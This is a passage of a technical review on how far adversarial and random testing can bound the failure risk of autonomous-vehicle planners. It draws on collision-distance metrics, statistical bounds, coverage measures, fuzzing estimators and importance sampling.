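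The test starts with paths on which an adversary, such as a pedestrian, crosses the road safely. For each safe path $\phi$, a program looks for similar paths $\psi$ on which the pedestrian collides with the car, called kamikaze paths. The program has an imperfect model of the car and earns points for causing a collision, but loses points for straying from the safe path. The measure is the average distance between each safe path and its kamikaze paths:

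$$\text{SKD} = \frac{1}{|\Psi|}\sum_{\phi \in \Phi}\,\sum_{\psi \in \Psi(\phi)} d(\phi, \psi)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of safe paths, $\Psi(\phi)$ is the set of kamikaze paths found for $\phi$, and $\Psi$ is the set of all the kamikaze paths. The distance $d$ is the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never backwards, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.

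Cai Huang and Kurniawati first tested the measure on nine simple controllers that differed only in how early they braked for a pedestrian. Controllers that braked earlier had larger Safe-Kamikaze Distances and fewer collisions, as they should. They then tested a learned controller in CARLA. It had no collisions when pedestrians followed the safe paths, so its collision rate did not indicate its safety margin. Its Safe-Kamikaze Distance was 2.31 with computer-generated safe paths and 5.70 with paths from recordings of real pedestrians.

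Both numbers are for the same controller, so the gap between them comes from the test conditions. Testers would have to use the same safe paths for every planner they compare. Even then the ranking could be wrong, because the distance doesn't always change with the collision rate. The controller that braked latest had nearly the same collision rate with both sets of paths, 80% and 79%, but its distances differed by more than 0.5. Cai Huang and Kurniawati explain that this controller usually braked too late to stop, so random variation in its braking mattered a great deal, but the program that generated the kamikaze paths did not model that variation.

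They also prove an upper limit on how often a kamikaze path lies very close to a safe one. If the distances have mean $\delta$ and variance $V$, the probability of a distance of at most $\eta$, for $\eta$ smaller than $\delta$, is no more than

$$\frac{V + 2\eta\delta}{V + \delta^2}$$

If the distances have a variance of 1, the probability of a distance of 0.5 or less is at most 60% when the mean is 2 and at most 29% when the mean is 4. These are only upper limits, so the actual probabilities could be in the opposite order. Cai Huang and Kurniawati suggest that testers can reduce the variance by sampling more paths, but this seems to be a mistake, because more samples make the estimate of the average distance more precise without making the distances less spread out.

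A practical advantage of the measure is its predictable computing time. Each simulation took less than 11 seconds, and 500 of them took less than 25 minutes on a desktop computer with four processor cores. The number of simulations can stay the same for a more robust planner, whereas searching for a first failure takes longer as failures become rarer.

But the distance still depends on the search, and a program that is bad at finding nearby kamikaze paths will return distant ones and make the car look safer. Cai Huang and Kurniawati also accept only kamikaze paths within a maximum distance of the safe path. The average distance can't exceed that maximum, so the limit can hide differences between robust planners, as leaving out censored searches can.

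Distance and effort can also rank planners differently when both searches work perfectly. In the earlier example with 10,000 braking gaps, if planner A's 100 failures are scattered at random, the nearest one is about 50 settings away on average. If planner B's 10 failures lie together in the middle of the range, the average distance is about 2,500 settings. B then looks 50 times as robust by distance, but an adversary who follows near misses needs only about a fifth as many attempts to defeat B as to defeat A.

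## What does a random search that finds nothing show?

If 150 random attempts cause no failure, a tester can be fairly confident that an attacker who also picks disturbances at random will need about 50 attempts or more on average. More random testing without a failure would raise that figure, but an attacker who knows where to look may still need only one attempt.

### A limit on the failure probability

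Let $p$ again be the probability that a randomly drawn disturbance causes a failure, so that $n$ independent attempts all end safely with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 5%, only about one search in 2,200 would get through 150 attempts without a failure. If $p$ were 2%, about one in 21 would. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of error can rule out every value of $p$ that gives a clean search less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

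$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 150 attempts this is 1.98%. Since a random attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average, the mean effort is at least 50.6 attempts.

The approximation $3/n$ is well known in medicine, where researchers use it when a small trial shows no side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that also works for other risks of error. With a 1% risk of error, for example, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and 150 clean attempts show only that $p$ is below 3.0% and the mean effort is above 33 attempts.

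Corso and colleagues give a valid but much looser limit based on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of any bounded quantity. It puts $p$ below 11% after 150 clean attempts and needs about 4,600 to get below 2%.

As Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, "95% confidence" means that if $p$ were above the limit, the search would have had at most a 5% chance of finding no failures. It does not mean that $p$ has a 95% probability of being below the limit.

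Halving the limit takes twice as many attempts. Getting it down to 0.1% takes 2,995 attempts, or 125 days at MITRE's speed of one drive per hour.

Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 random episodes without a collision, which puts $p$ for the truck planner below 0.15% and the mean effort at 668 attempts or more. But their trained search caused a collision within 124 attempts. The results are consistent because the minimum of 668 applies only to an adversary who draws errors from the same noise model as the random search.

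### When 150 attempts count for less

This calculation would not strictly apply to PARAPET's 150 guided attempts, because the signs did not come from a fixed distribution, so there is no single $p$ to bound. Treating them as random draws would introduce adaptive bias. Molina-Markham and colleagues also ran 100 starting drives. If they chose the signs for those drives at random and found no counterexample, those drives alone would put $p$ below 3%.

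Even random attempts may not be independent. If the 150 drives are 15 batches of ten identical drives, the limit on $p$ rises from 2% to 18%.

Dependence between tests is hard to avoid on the road, because one moment of driving leads into the next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, regard independence as an approximation at best for software that repeatedly decides whether to intervene in a vehicle's driving. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, surprisingly, when tests may be correlated, seeing some failures can allow a tester's confidence in a planner to grow towards certainty. One likely reason is that a long run of safe tests could mean either that the planner is good or that the tests keep repeating each other, and a few scattered failures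 make repetition less plausible.

The tester must also classify each attempt correctly. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe drive in which the vehicle braked does not show that braking was necessary. To find out, the tester has to work out what would have happened without braking, usually with another simulation that may also be wrong. If a tester's checks catch only half of all failures, 150 attempts with no detected failure limit $p$ to 4%, not 2%.

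### The chance that the next search succeeds

A limit on $p$ does not give the probability that the next attacker will succeed. To calculate that, the tester needs a prior, a distribution describing their beliefs about $p$ before the search. The simplest prior is uniform and treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

After $n$ attempts without a failure, Bayes' theorem changes the density of $p$ from 1 to $(n+1)(1-p)^n$, which is highest near zero. Averaging over this density gives the probability that the next $m$ attempts also find nothing:

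$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^m \,(n+1)(1-p)^n \, dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

With $m = 1$, this gives the residual risk, the probability that the next attempt reveals a failure. It is $1/(n+2)$, or 0.66% after 150 attempts.

The formula equals one half when $m = n+1$, which gives the attacker a 50% chance of success. After 150 clean attempts, for example, that takes another 151. With this prior, a tester who has made a million clean attempts should still expect another million to find a failure about half the time.

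With a uniform prior, the expected number of attempts is infinite before any testing, and the expected number of further attempts is still infinite after the first search, no matter how long that search was.

The uniform prior is hard to defend for a planner that is nearly ready for use, because it gives the planner a 50% chance of failing on the first attempt. Zhao and colleagues also consider the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values of $p$ near 0 and 1. They report that regulatory guidance suggests this prior. The table shows what four testers with different priors should believe after the same 150 clean attempts.

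| Belief about $p$ before the search | Chance that the next attempt fails | Chance of a failure within 1,000 more | Further attempts for even odds | Mean further attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher values are more likely (density $2p$) | 1.3% | 98% | 63 | 152 |
| Uniform | 0.66% | 87% | 151 | Infinite |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.33% | 64% | About 450 | Infinite |
| 50% chance that no failure exists, otherwise uniform | 0.004% | 0.6% | Never reached | Infinite |

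The first tester is almost certain that an attacker with 1,000 attempts will succeed, while the last is almost certain that the attacker will fail. The 150 attempts cannot show which tester is right, because a search that finds no failures gives little information about how $p$ is distributed close to zero.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* argues that software for autonomous vehicles cannot be expected to be free of faults, since it relies on imperfect machine learning. That is a good reason to reject the last prior for a planner's behaviour in general. The prior may still be reasonable for a test that involves only one kind of disturbance, because a planner with many faults may have none that a tilted stop sign can trigger.

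Zhao and colleagues avoid choosing a complete prior. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that $p$ is at most 0.0002. It then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief. If $\theta$ is the tester's prior confidence that $p \leq \epsilon$, then after $n$ clean attempts the confidence that $p \leq b$, for a limit $b$ above $\epsilon$, is at least

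$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0002$ and $b = 0.02$, a tester who starts with 90% confidence can be over 99% confident that $p$ is at most 2% after 150 clean attempts, and would have reached 95% after 38. A tester who starts with 10% confidence gets to 69% after the same 150 attempts and needs 258 to reach 95%.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for fatal accidents. They calculated how many miles without a fatality would show, with 95% confidence, that autonomous vehicles are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the vehicles were a hundred times safer than people would need 69 million miles, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million. The classical calculation gives 275 million.

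The tester needs a basis for the prior confidence, such as having verified a simple safety system that can stop the vehicle. The prior confidence also limits what testing can show. In this example, no number of clean attempts can justify a claim that $p$ is below 0.0002, because the tester has stated no belief about smaller values.

### What 299 random draws guarantee

A search that records how close each attempt came to a failure can support a more detailed claim. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, draw test conditions uniformly from the space of possibilities, score each result, and keep the worst score. They prove that with $N$ draws, the tester can have confidence $\gamma$ that at most a share $\epsilon$ of the space would score worse, provided that

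$$N \geq \frac{\log(1-\gamma)}{\log(1-\epsilon)}$$

For 95% confidence and a share of 1%, $N$ is 299. If at least one draw lands in the worst 1% of the space, no more than 1% of the space can be worse than the worst draw. The probability that all 299 draws miss that 1% is $0.99^{299}$, which is just under 5%.

If 299 random braking manoeuvres all leave the vehicle at least 1.2 metres from the car ahead, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the permitted manoeuvres would bring it closer than that. If the tester records only whether each attempt failed, the guarantee is just the earlier limit on $p$.

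Akella and colleagues tried this on three simulated robots that had to reach their goals within 30 seconds while staying at least 0.15 metres apart. A score below zero meant the robots had broken this requirement. The researchers made 500 random draws, enough to be 99.9999% confident that at most 2.75% of the space would score below the lowest draw. The lowest score was 0.0103, so the robots narrowly met the requirement in the worst draw. In a further 20,000 draws, 0.13% scored lower than that.

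They then repeated the whole procedure 50 times. The guarantee held every time, but the lowest score in one repeat was −2.26. The first 500 draws had therefore missed failures that another 500 draws from the same space found.

The required number of draws does not depend on how many parameters the test has. With six robots instead of three, Akella and colleagues again used 500 draws, and the share of worse results never exceeded 1.5%. The score can be any measurable quantity. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Nonlinear Safety-Critical Optimal Control*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2023) used 460 draws to estimate how long a robot's controller might take to compute its next move. The slowest computation took 0.043 seconds, and they could be 99% confident that at least 99% of cases would be no slower.

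Newer guarantees still rely on independent draws. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of recorded disturbances to bound the probability that a system stays safe over a fixed number of steps. The method doesn't require knowing the distribution of the disturbances, but it assumes that every disturbance, in the sample and in later use, is drawn independently from that distribution. An attacker who picks disturbances on purpose breaks that assumption. The method also requires knowing exactly how the system responds to each disturbance, and a tester who treats the planner as a black box doesn't know this.

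### What 1% can hide

A dangerous region that covers only 1% of a space with several parameters can still span much of each parameter's range. If the region spans a fraction $w$ of the range of each of $d$ parameters, its share of the space is $w^d$. PARAPET's stop signs have five parameters, and $0.4^5$ is about 0.01, so a region that covers 1% of that space can span about 40% of every parameter's range.

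Suppose a sign's roll, pitch and yaw can each vary from −25° to 25°, and its height by half a foot (about 15 centimetres) either way. The dangerous region could then include every sign whose three angles each fall within a certain 20° span, whose height falls within a certain 12-centimetre band, and whose alteration has a strength within a certain 40% of its range. Someone with a ladder and a tape measure could mount such a sign on the first try.

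As the number of parameters grows, 299 draws still suffice for the 1% guarantee, but the region that the 1% can hide gets wider.

| Number of parameters | Share of each range that a 1% region can span |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 20 | 79% |

The row for 20 parameters would apply to an attacker who sets a car's acceleration once a second for 20 seconds. If the planner failed whenever the acceleration stayed within a band covering 79% of its range for the whole drive, 299 random manoeuvres would still have about a 5% chance of finding no failure.

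Finding smaller regions takes far more draws. A region that spans 10% of each of five ranges covers 0.001% of the space, and a tester needs about 300,000 random draws for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. At an hour per drive, those draws would take 34 years. An attacker who knew about this region would have to mount the sign within a 5° span on each axis, which is still feasible by hand.

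Whether a set of dangerous cases makes up 1% of the space also depends on the scale the tester uses for the parameters. In PARAPET, a lower value of $c$ means a more strongly altered sign. If a tester draws $c$ evenly between 0.001 and 0.01, 11% of the signs have a value below 0.002. If the tester draws the logarithm of $c$ evenly instead, which is also a valid choice, 30% do.

If outcomes are partly random, each disturbance counts toward the unsafe share in proportion to how often it causes a failure. An unsafe share of 1% might mean that 1% of the signs always cause a failure, or that 10% of them cause one a tenth of the time.

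*A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (2021) calls a system almost safe if it is safe everywhere except in an arbitrarily small part of the scenario space, and argues that absolute safety has little practical value as a standard. Almost-safety is a sensible standard for ordinary traffic, but an attacker can aim for the small part where the system isn't safe.

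### Can coverage metrics fill the gap?

Molina-Markham and colleagues hoped that probabilistic, disturbance-space or state-space coverage would help them estimate how hard a counterexample is to find.

Probabilistic coverage is just the limit on $p$. Testers can reach a given limit with fewer drives by using importance sampling, which tests dangerous conditions more often than the chosen distribution would and then corrects for the difference. The result is still an average over that distribution.

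Disturbance-space coverage depends on the gaps between tests. The radius of the largest gap, called dispersion, is hard to compute with many parameters, so Corso and colleagues describe an average version that lays a grid of $n$ points over the space, with spacing $\delta$:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\min(d_j, \delta)}{\delta}$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance from grid point $j$ to the nearest test. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a metric of this kind to report how well its tests cover the possible inputs.

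In the braking example, suppose the grid has a point at every metre from 5 to 50. Testing every fifth metre gives coverage of 22%, and testing every metre gives 100%. But if the planner crashes only at gaps between 12.3 and 12.7 metres, even a search with 100% coverage will miss every crash.

Another measure, star discrepancy, compares the share of tests in each region with that region's share of the space. A search scores well if the two shares are close in every region, so the score depends more on how evenly the tests are spread than on how densely. Tests at ten evenly spaced braking gaps between 5 and 50 metres already score 90%, though the gaps are 4.5 metres apart.

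Evenly spaced tests can also do worse than random ones. Suppose a tester tries every combination of three values for each of the five stop-sign parameters, with the yaw set to −17°, 0° or 17°. If the planner fails at every yaw between −15° and −2° and nowhere else, all 243 tests miss the failures, even though they fill 26% of the space. Twenty random draws would almost certainly include at least one failure.

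State-space coverage may never get high, because the disturbances can't produce some situations. As one remedy, Corso and colleagues describe tracking the growth of coverage and stopping when new drives add almost nothing. If 100 more drives raise coverage from 30% to 31%, for example, the growth is 0.01 percentage points per drive. However, growth also stalls when a search keeps producing similar drives, so slow growth may only mean that the search is stuck.

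None of these metrics gives a useful lower limit on the effort needed by an adversary who chooses disturbances deliberately. That effort depends on $M$, the highest failure probability of any permitted disturbance, and every metric can look excellent even when $M$ is 1. After any finite number of safe tests in a continuous space, some untested disturbance may still always cause a crash, so the tests show only that the adversary needs at least one attempt.

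A tester could show more by knowing how quickly the outcome can change between tests. If tilting a sign by one degree never changes the stopping distance by more than 20 centimetres, and the car stops 1.5 metres before the line in one test, then it also stops in time at every angle within 7 degrees of that test. Enough such tests would cover the whole space and show that no adversary could find a counterexample. Wu and colleagues note that several existing methods need constants of this kind. They are hard to obtain for a planner because a detector may recognise a sign at one angle and miss it at the next, so the car goes from stopping normally to not braking at all.

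Without such a constant, the tester has to assume how much better than random the adversary is at causing failures. If an attacker's choices are never more than $k$ times as likely as random ones to cause a failure, the mean effort is at least $1/(kp)$. Uesato and colleagues' guided search found crashes of a racing agent about 200 times as fast as random search. Against an attacker with the same advantage, 150 random attempts without a failure give a lower limit of a quarter of an attempt, which is uninformative because any attack takes at least one. Raising the limit to 50 attempts would take about 30,000 random attempts without a failure, or more than three years of driving at an hour each.

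## Can a guided search be extrapolated to a stronger adversary?

A tester can estimate what a guided search would find if it ran for longer, but these estimates have been wrong by factors of more than a hundred, and they don't cover an adversary with a better search. Most of the estimation methods come from fuzzing, which tests software automatically on large numbers of generated inputs. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google had been fuzzing its own and other software on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser this way.

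Fuzzers that draw their inputs at random from a fixed distribution correspond to random search for planners. Greybox fuzzers, which correspond to guided search, record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new parts, and alter those to make the next ones. People who use either kind have the same problem as people testing planners when a long campaign finds nothing.

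### Counting what has turned up only once

*STADS* (2018) treats testing like an ecological survey. Ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest want to know how many species they have missed. A tester can treat each part of a program as a species and estimate the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next input reaches a part that no earlier input reached.

The standard estimate of it comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If $f_1$ species have turned up exactly once in $n$ samples, the estimated discovery probability is

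$$\hat{U}(n) = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a tester runs 200 random drives and sorts them by kind of behaviour, such as a normal stop or hard braking after a late detection. If six kinds have occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next drive shows a new kind is 6/200, or 3%.

The reason is that any of the 200 drives, had it come last, would have shown something new only if no other drive showed the same kind of behaviour. This is true of six drives. If the drives are independent draws from a fixed distribution, each was equally likely to come last, so the next drive has about a 6 in 200 chance of showing something new.

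*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the chance that the next drive fails when none has failed so far. The first failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so the residual risk can't exceed the chance that the next drive shows a new kind of behaviour.

The estimate can be imprecise when $n$ is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error can reach about $0.61/n$. That is a typical error of 5.5 percentage points with 200 drives, which is larger than the 3% estimate, and less than 0.1 points with a million inputs.

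For a random search, the simple limit of $3/n$ is usually tighter anyway. After 200 drives without a failure, it puts the failure probability below 1.5%. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for showing whether a search is still turning up new behaviour, and Böhme gives a formula for how the discovery probability should fall after $m$ more attempts:

$$\hat{U}(n+m) = \hat{U}(n)\left(1 + \frac{f_1}{n\hat{f}_0}\right)^{-(m+1)}, \qquad \hat{f}_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

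Here $f_2$ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly twice, and $\hat{f}_0$ estimates the number that have not occurred at all. If three kinds have occurred twice, $\hat{f}_0$ is 6, and the discovery probability should fall from 3% to 1.1% after another 200 drives. But *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these methods to deployed machine-learning systems, describes this estimate of unseen species as a lower bound. If 60 kinds remain unseen, the formula gives a discovery probability of 2.7% after the same 200 drives.

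### Two errors in opposite directions

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for random fuzzing substantially understate the risk in guided campaigns. An engineer who relied on them might have to test orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk. The cause is adaptive bias. A guided search gets better at finding things as it goes, but the estimators treat early and late attempts alike.

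Suppose a guided search makes 900 drives, and every kind of behaviour in them occurs at least twice. On drive 901, an odd lane change by another car produces a new kind of near miss. One kind has now occurred exactly once in 901 drives, so the Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability is 0.11%. But the search then tries variations of that lane change, and perhaps one in ten shows something new. The true discovery probability is then 10%, about 90 times the estimate.

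Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that Good-Turing can also be far too high, even in random fuzzing, because one run of a program reaches many parts and some parts are reachable only through others. In their example, after 99 runs, four parts have been reached by only one run each. Run 100 enters a rarely used section and passes through about a thousand new parts in sequence. The number of parts reached by only one run jumps to 1,021, so the Good-Turing estimate becomes 1,021/100, or 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1.

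Lee and Böhme count runs instead of parts:

$$\hat{m} = \frac{\text{number of runs that contain at least one part reached only once}}{n}$$

In the example, three of the 100 runs contain such a part, so the estimate is 0.03. The idea comes from statisticians who studied Chinese poetry, where several rare characters can appear together in one line.

They compared the two estimates on eight programs during 24 hours of random fuzzing. To find the true discovery probability, they ran the fuzzer for an equal number of additional inputs and counted how many reached something new. The new estimate's median error was one-fifth of Good-Turing's. A tester who stopped once the estimate fell below a chosen threshold would waste about a seventh as much time with the new estimate as with Good-Turing. On SQLite, a database program, the true discovery probability fell to 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The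 new estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes and Good-Turing after almost six hours.

Even the new estimate is far above the chance of finding a bug, because most newly reached parts of a program don't contain one. On four programs with bugs that random fuzzing could find, the estimate was too high by average factors of about 40 to 350.

The two findings are compatible. The Good-Turing estimate is too high when one run reveals many related things, and too low when the search learns from its results (adaptive bias). These errors vary in size, so a tester cannot count on them to cancel out. Assigning each drive to a single kind of behaviour, as in the example of 200 drives, removes the first error but not adaptive bias, which makes the planner look safer than it is.

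Corrections for adaptive bias are still unreliable. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators on guided fuzzing. One counts only the discoveries made since the fuzzer last saved a new input, and its estimates were too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average. Another makes a separate estimate for each saved input and averages them, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input. Its estimates were too high by a factor of about 70, or about 33 after Lee and Böhme changed it to count runs instead of parts. Overestimates waste testing time, and underestimates can lead a tester to stop too early.

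Böhme and colleagues argue that adaptive bias shrinks as a campaign goes on, so a longer campaign might avoid the problem. Other researchers have suggested that the bias becomes negligible once the number of parts seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. In February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues published a plan to test this, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, but have no results so far. They warn that the bias could level off or even grow again. The theorem behind the suggestion assumes that all parts are equally likely to turn up, which fits planners poorly because crashes are much rarer than ordinary stops.

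Even a perfect estimate would describe only the next attempt by the same search. For example, Warner and colleagues' trained search kept causing similar collisions with a truck planner, so its discovery probability could have fallen close to zero even if a different search could still have found other kinds of collision.

### The failure region that nobody sampled

Testers can also use a guided search to estimate the failure rate, through importance sampling. If they draw disturbances from a distribution $q$ that favours dangerous ones, instead of the ordinary distribution $p$, they give each failure a weight equal to the ratio of the two, $w(\mathbf{x}) = p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$. If $F$ is the set of tested disturbances that caused a failure and $n$ is the number of test drives, the estimated failure rate is

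$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\mathbf{x} \in F} w(\mathbf{x})$$

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can go badly wrong without any visible sign. In its example, failures occur at both ends of a normal distribution, but the tester knows about only one.

Suppose a self-driving car's sensor misjudges the sideways position of another car, with normally distributed errors. The self-driving car crashes if an error is at least 4 standard deviations to the left or at least 3 to the right. The tester knows only about the crashes on the left, so they draw their test errors from a normal distribution centred 4 standard deviations to the left.

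| | Errors of 4 or more to the left | Errors of 3 or more to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in ordinary driving | 0.0032% | 0.135% |
| Chance that a test drive has such an error | 50% | 1 in 780 billion |

After 10,000 test drives, the tester will almost certainly have seen no crash on the right. The estimated failure rate will be about 0.0032%, with a measured standard error of only 2% of that figure. The true rate is 0.138%, about 44 times higher. The tester would conclude that an adversary who draws errors at random from the ordinary distribution needs about 31,600 attempts on average, but the real average is 724.

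The method is still mathematically unbiased. If a test drive landed 3 standard deviations to the right, its weight would be about 485 million, and the estimate would be far too high. Averaged over unlimited repeats of the experiment, these overestimates would balance the usual underestimates, but no tester will ever see such an overestimate.

In this example, 10,000 ordinary random drives would have exposed the mistake, because about 14 of them would have crashed. A tester can get most of that protection by drawing half the disturbances from $p$ and half from the guided distribution. No weight can then exceed 2, and a common kind of failure will show up, though a rare one could still go unseen.

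In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested a simple version of the cross-entropy method on a two-dimensional example with two failure regions. It found only one region, and its estimate was about 50% too low, even though its measured relative error was mostly below 5%. They also simulated one car following another for a minute, with the lead driver changing acceleration at random every four seconds. Two common methods gave stable estimates that were probably too low, because other methods gave higher estimates even though they could also miss failures.

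They solve this by calculating an upper limit on the failure probability instead of estimating it directly. They train a neural network to mark out a region that contains every failure, then estimate the probability of that larger region. To guarantee that it contains every failure, they assume that if a disturbance causes a failure, any more extreme disturbance does too. This is plausible when the disturbance is how hard the car ahead brakes. It does not hold for a planner that crashes when the car ahead brakes at a gap of 12 metres but handles both shorter and longer gaps.

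### One failure in 1,250 miles

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used related methods to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, which had by then driven more than 10 million miles on public highways. They ran it in the CARLA simulator, on a highway with five other cars, and varied the weather, the starting positions and the other drivers' behaviour. Each drive lasted up to ten seconds and counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

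The search used adaptive multilevel splitting, which starts with random drives, discards the safest, and replaces them with altered copies of the more dangerous ones. It repeats this with increasingly strict standards of danger, then estimates the failure probability by multiplying together the shares of drives that meet each standard. If a tenth of the drives meet each of four successive standards, the estimate is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000.

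OpenPilot failed in roughly 1 in 10,000 simulations, which Norden and colleagues convert to one failure in 1,250 miles. For the rarest events, splitting had up to ten times less variance than random search with the same number of simulations, but random search was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. The researchers then trained a generative model on the failures splitting found, and importance sampling with this model reduced the variance about a hundredfold.

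The failures formed four groups, combining bright sunlight or rain with low or high relative speed. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception system correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead. The planner did not allow for this uncertainty and accelerated into that car. Testing the perception system or the planner alone would not have revealed the problem.

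Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of failure their search can find depend on the number of samples and on how widely the altered copies range. They checked the failure rate against about 160,000 random simulations, which would contain about 16 failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000, so the search is unlikely to have missed a large region of failures. But a kind of failure that accounts for 5% of the total would have a 45% chance of not appearing in those simulations. Missing it would hardly change the estimated failure rate, yet an adversary who could reproduce it would need only a few attempts.

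The failure rate also depends on the simulation. CARLA had no model of the radar that most OpenPilot cars use, and a car with radar might have avoided some of the crashes. The tests also left out the system that disengages OpenPilot when the driver stops paying attention.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a more recent use of importance sampling. Its test environment selects the most critical car nearby and makes it behave dangerously more often, while the others drive naturally. The critical car's behaviour is a weighted mixture of natural and dangerous driving, so it still makes ordinary manoeuvres. A failure that requires two other cars to behave unusually at once would remain rare in such a test.

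### An adversary with 100 times the budget

Böhme and Falk used data from nearly 300 programs and found that a fuzzer with twice as many machines finds the same bugs in half the time. But to find new bugs in the same time, the number of machines must be multiplied by a constant factor, for example two, for each additional bug.

This makes sense if some bugs are much rarer than others. Suppose one bug turns up once in 1,000 inputs, another once in 10,000 and another once in 100,000. Each further bug then takes about ten times as many inputs to find. If $c$ is the number of new bugs found per doubling, a fuzzer with $k$ times the machines finds about this many more:

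$$c \log_2 k$$

Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of using hundreds of times as many machines from records of existing fuzzing campaigns. They divided the time taken to find each bug by the number of machines, so a bug found after 64 minutes on one machine counted as found after one minute on 64. This assumes that machines share every discovery immediately. Real machines would need time to coordinate, so finding new bugs would take even more machines than estimated.

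They illustrate the result with a company that runs its fuzzers on 100 times as many machines as before, finds five new bugs in a month and fixes them. An attacker with 100 times as many machines as the company now uses would find at most about five more. For an attacker with only twice as many machines as the company, they give at most a 15% chance of finding another bug. This seems to be a mistake, because five bugs per hundredfold increase is 0.75 bugs per doubling, which would give a chance of about 50% if discoveries happen independently.

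If the same rule holds for planners, a hundredfold increase in budget is $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, doublings. The table shows the effect for an adversary who continues the tester's own search, again assuming independent discoveries.

| New kinds of failure per doubling | Average number found with 100 times the budget | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 49% |
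| 0.01 | 0.066 | 6% |

The tester can't easily tell which row applies. Even if doublings find one new kind of failure on average, 37% of them find none. A tester whose last doubling found none could therefore still face an adversary who is almost certain to succeed.

Even if the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of failures found, an adversary needs only one failure. A tester who starts with a uniform prior over the failure rate and sees no failures in 150 random attempts should give an adversary a 99% chance of finding at least one in 15,000 more.

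Böhme and Falk's rule also assumes that the adversary uses the same search. An adversary with 100 times the budget could use some of it to find a better method, and the rule doesn't predict how much that would help.

Extra machines also help some searches less than the rule implies. A hundred machines could run 25,000 random drives in the ten days that MITRE's researchers needed for 250. But Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier drives to choose later ones, and when 100 drives run at once, none of them can be chosen using the results of the others.

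### From programs to planners

The experiments behind discovery estimates and the exponential cost rule used ordinary software, so applying either to planners is an inference. One problem is that driving behaviours have no natural list, whereas a tool can list the parts of a program automatically. If a tester counts every drive as a new behaviour, the Good-Turing estimate is always 100%. If the tester uses only the categories "safe" and "unsafe", the estimate after many safe drives is zero. Any figure in between depends on the tester's choice of categories.

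Driving simulators are also much slower. For their largest set, Böhme and Falk chose programs that could process more than 1,000 inputs per second, while MITRE's researchers completed one drive per hour. Estimates that work after a billion inputs may be useless after a few hundred drives.

*WM-Cov* (2026) comes close to using discovery rates for driving. It proposes a rule for when to stop testing a planner in a simulator built on a learned world model. The tester chooses thresholds and stops when a recent window of drives has produced few new situations and few new kinds of failure, and the uncertainty in the failure rate is small. The rule does not estimate the chance of a new discovery on the next drive, and a search that is stuck could satisfy its discovery conditions. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that the decision to stop should depend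 on how much residual risk the assessors will accept, after allowing for the simulator's inaccuracies.

Extreme value theory offers another way to extrapolate, from near misses to crashes. It fits a curve to the most dangerous results and extends it to the point of collision. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) does this with simulated traffic, using the time to collision. Suppose the time to collision falls below a threshold $u$ in a share $\zeta$ of drives. The estimated probability of a crash is then

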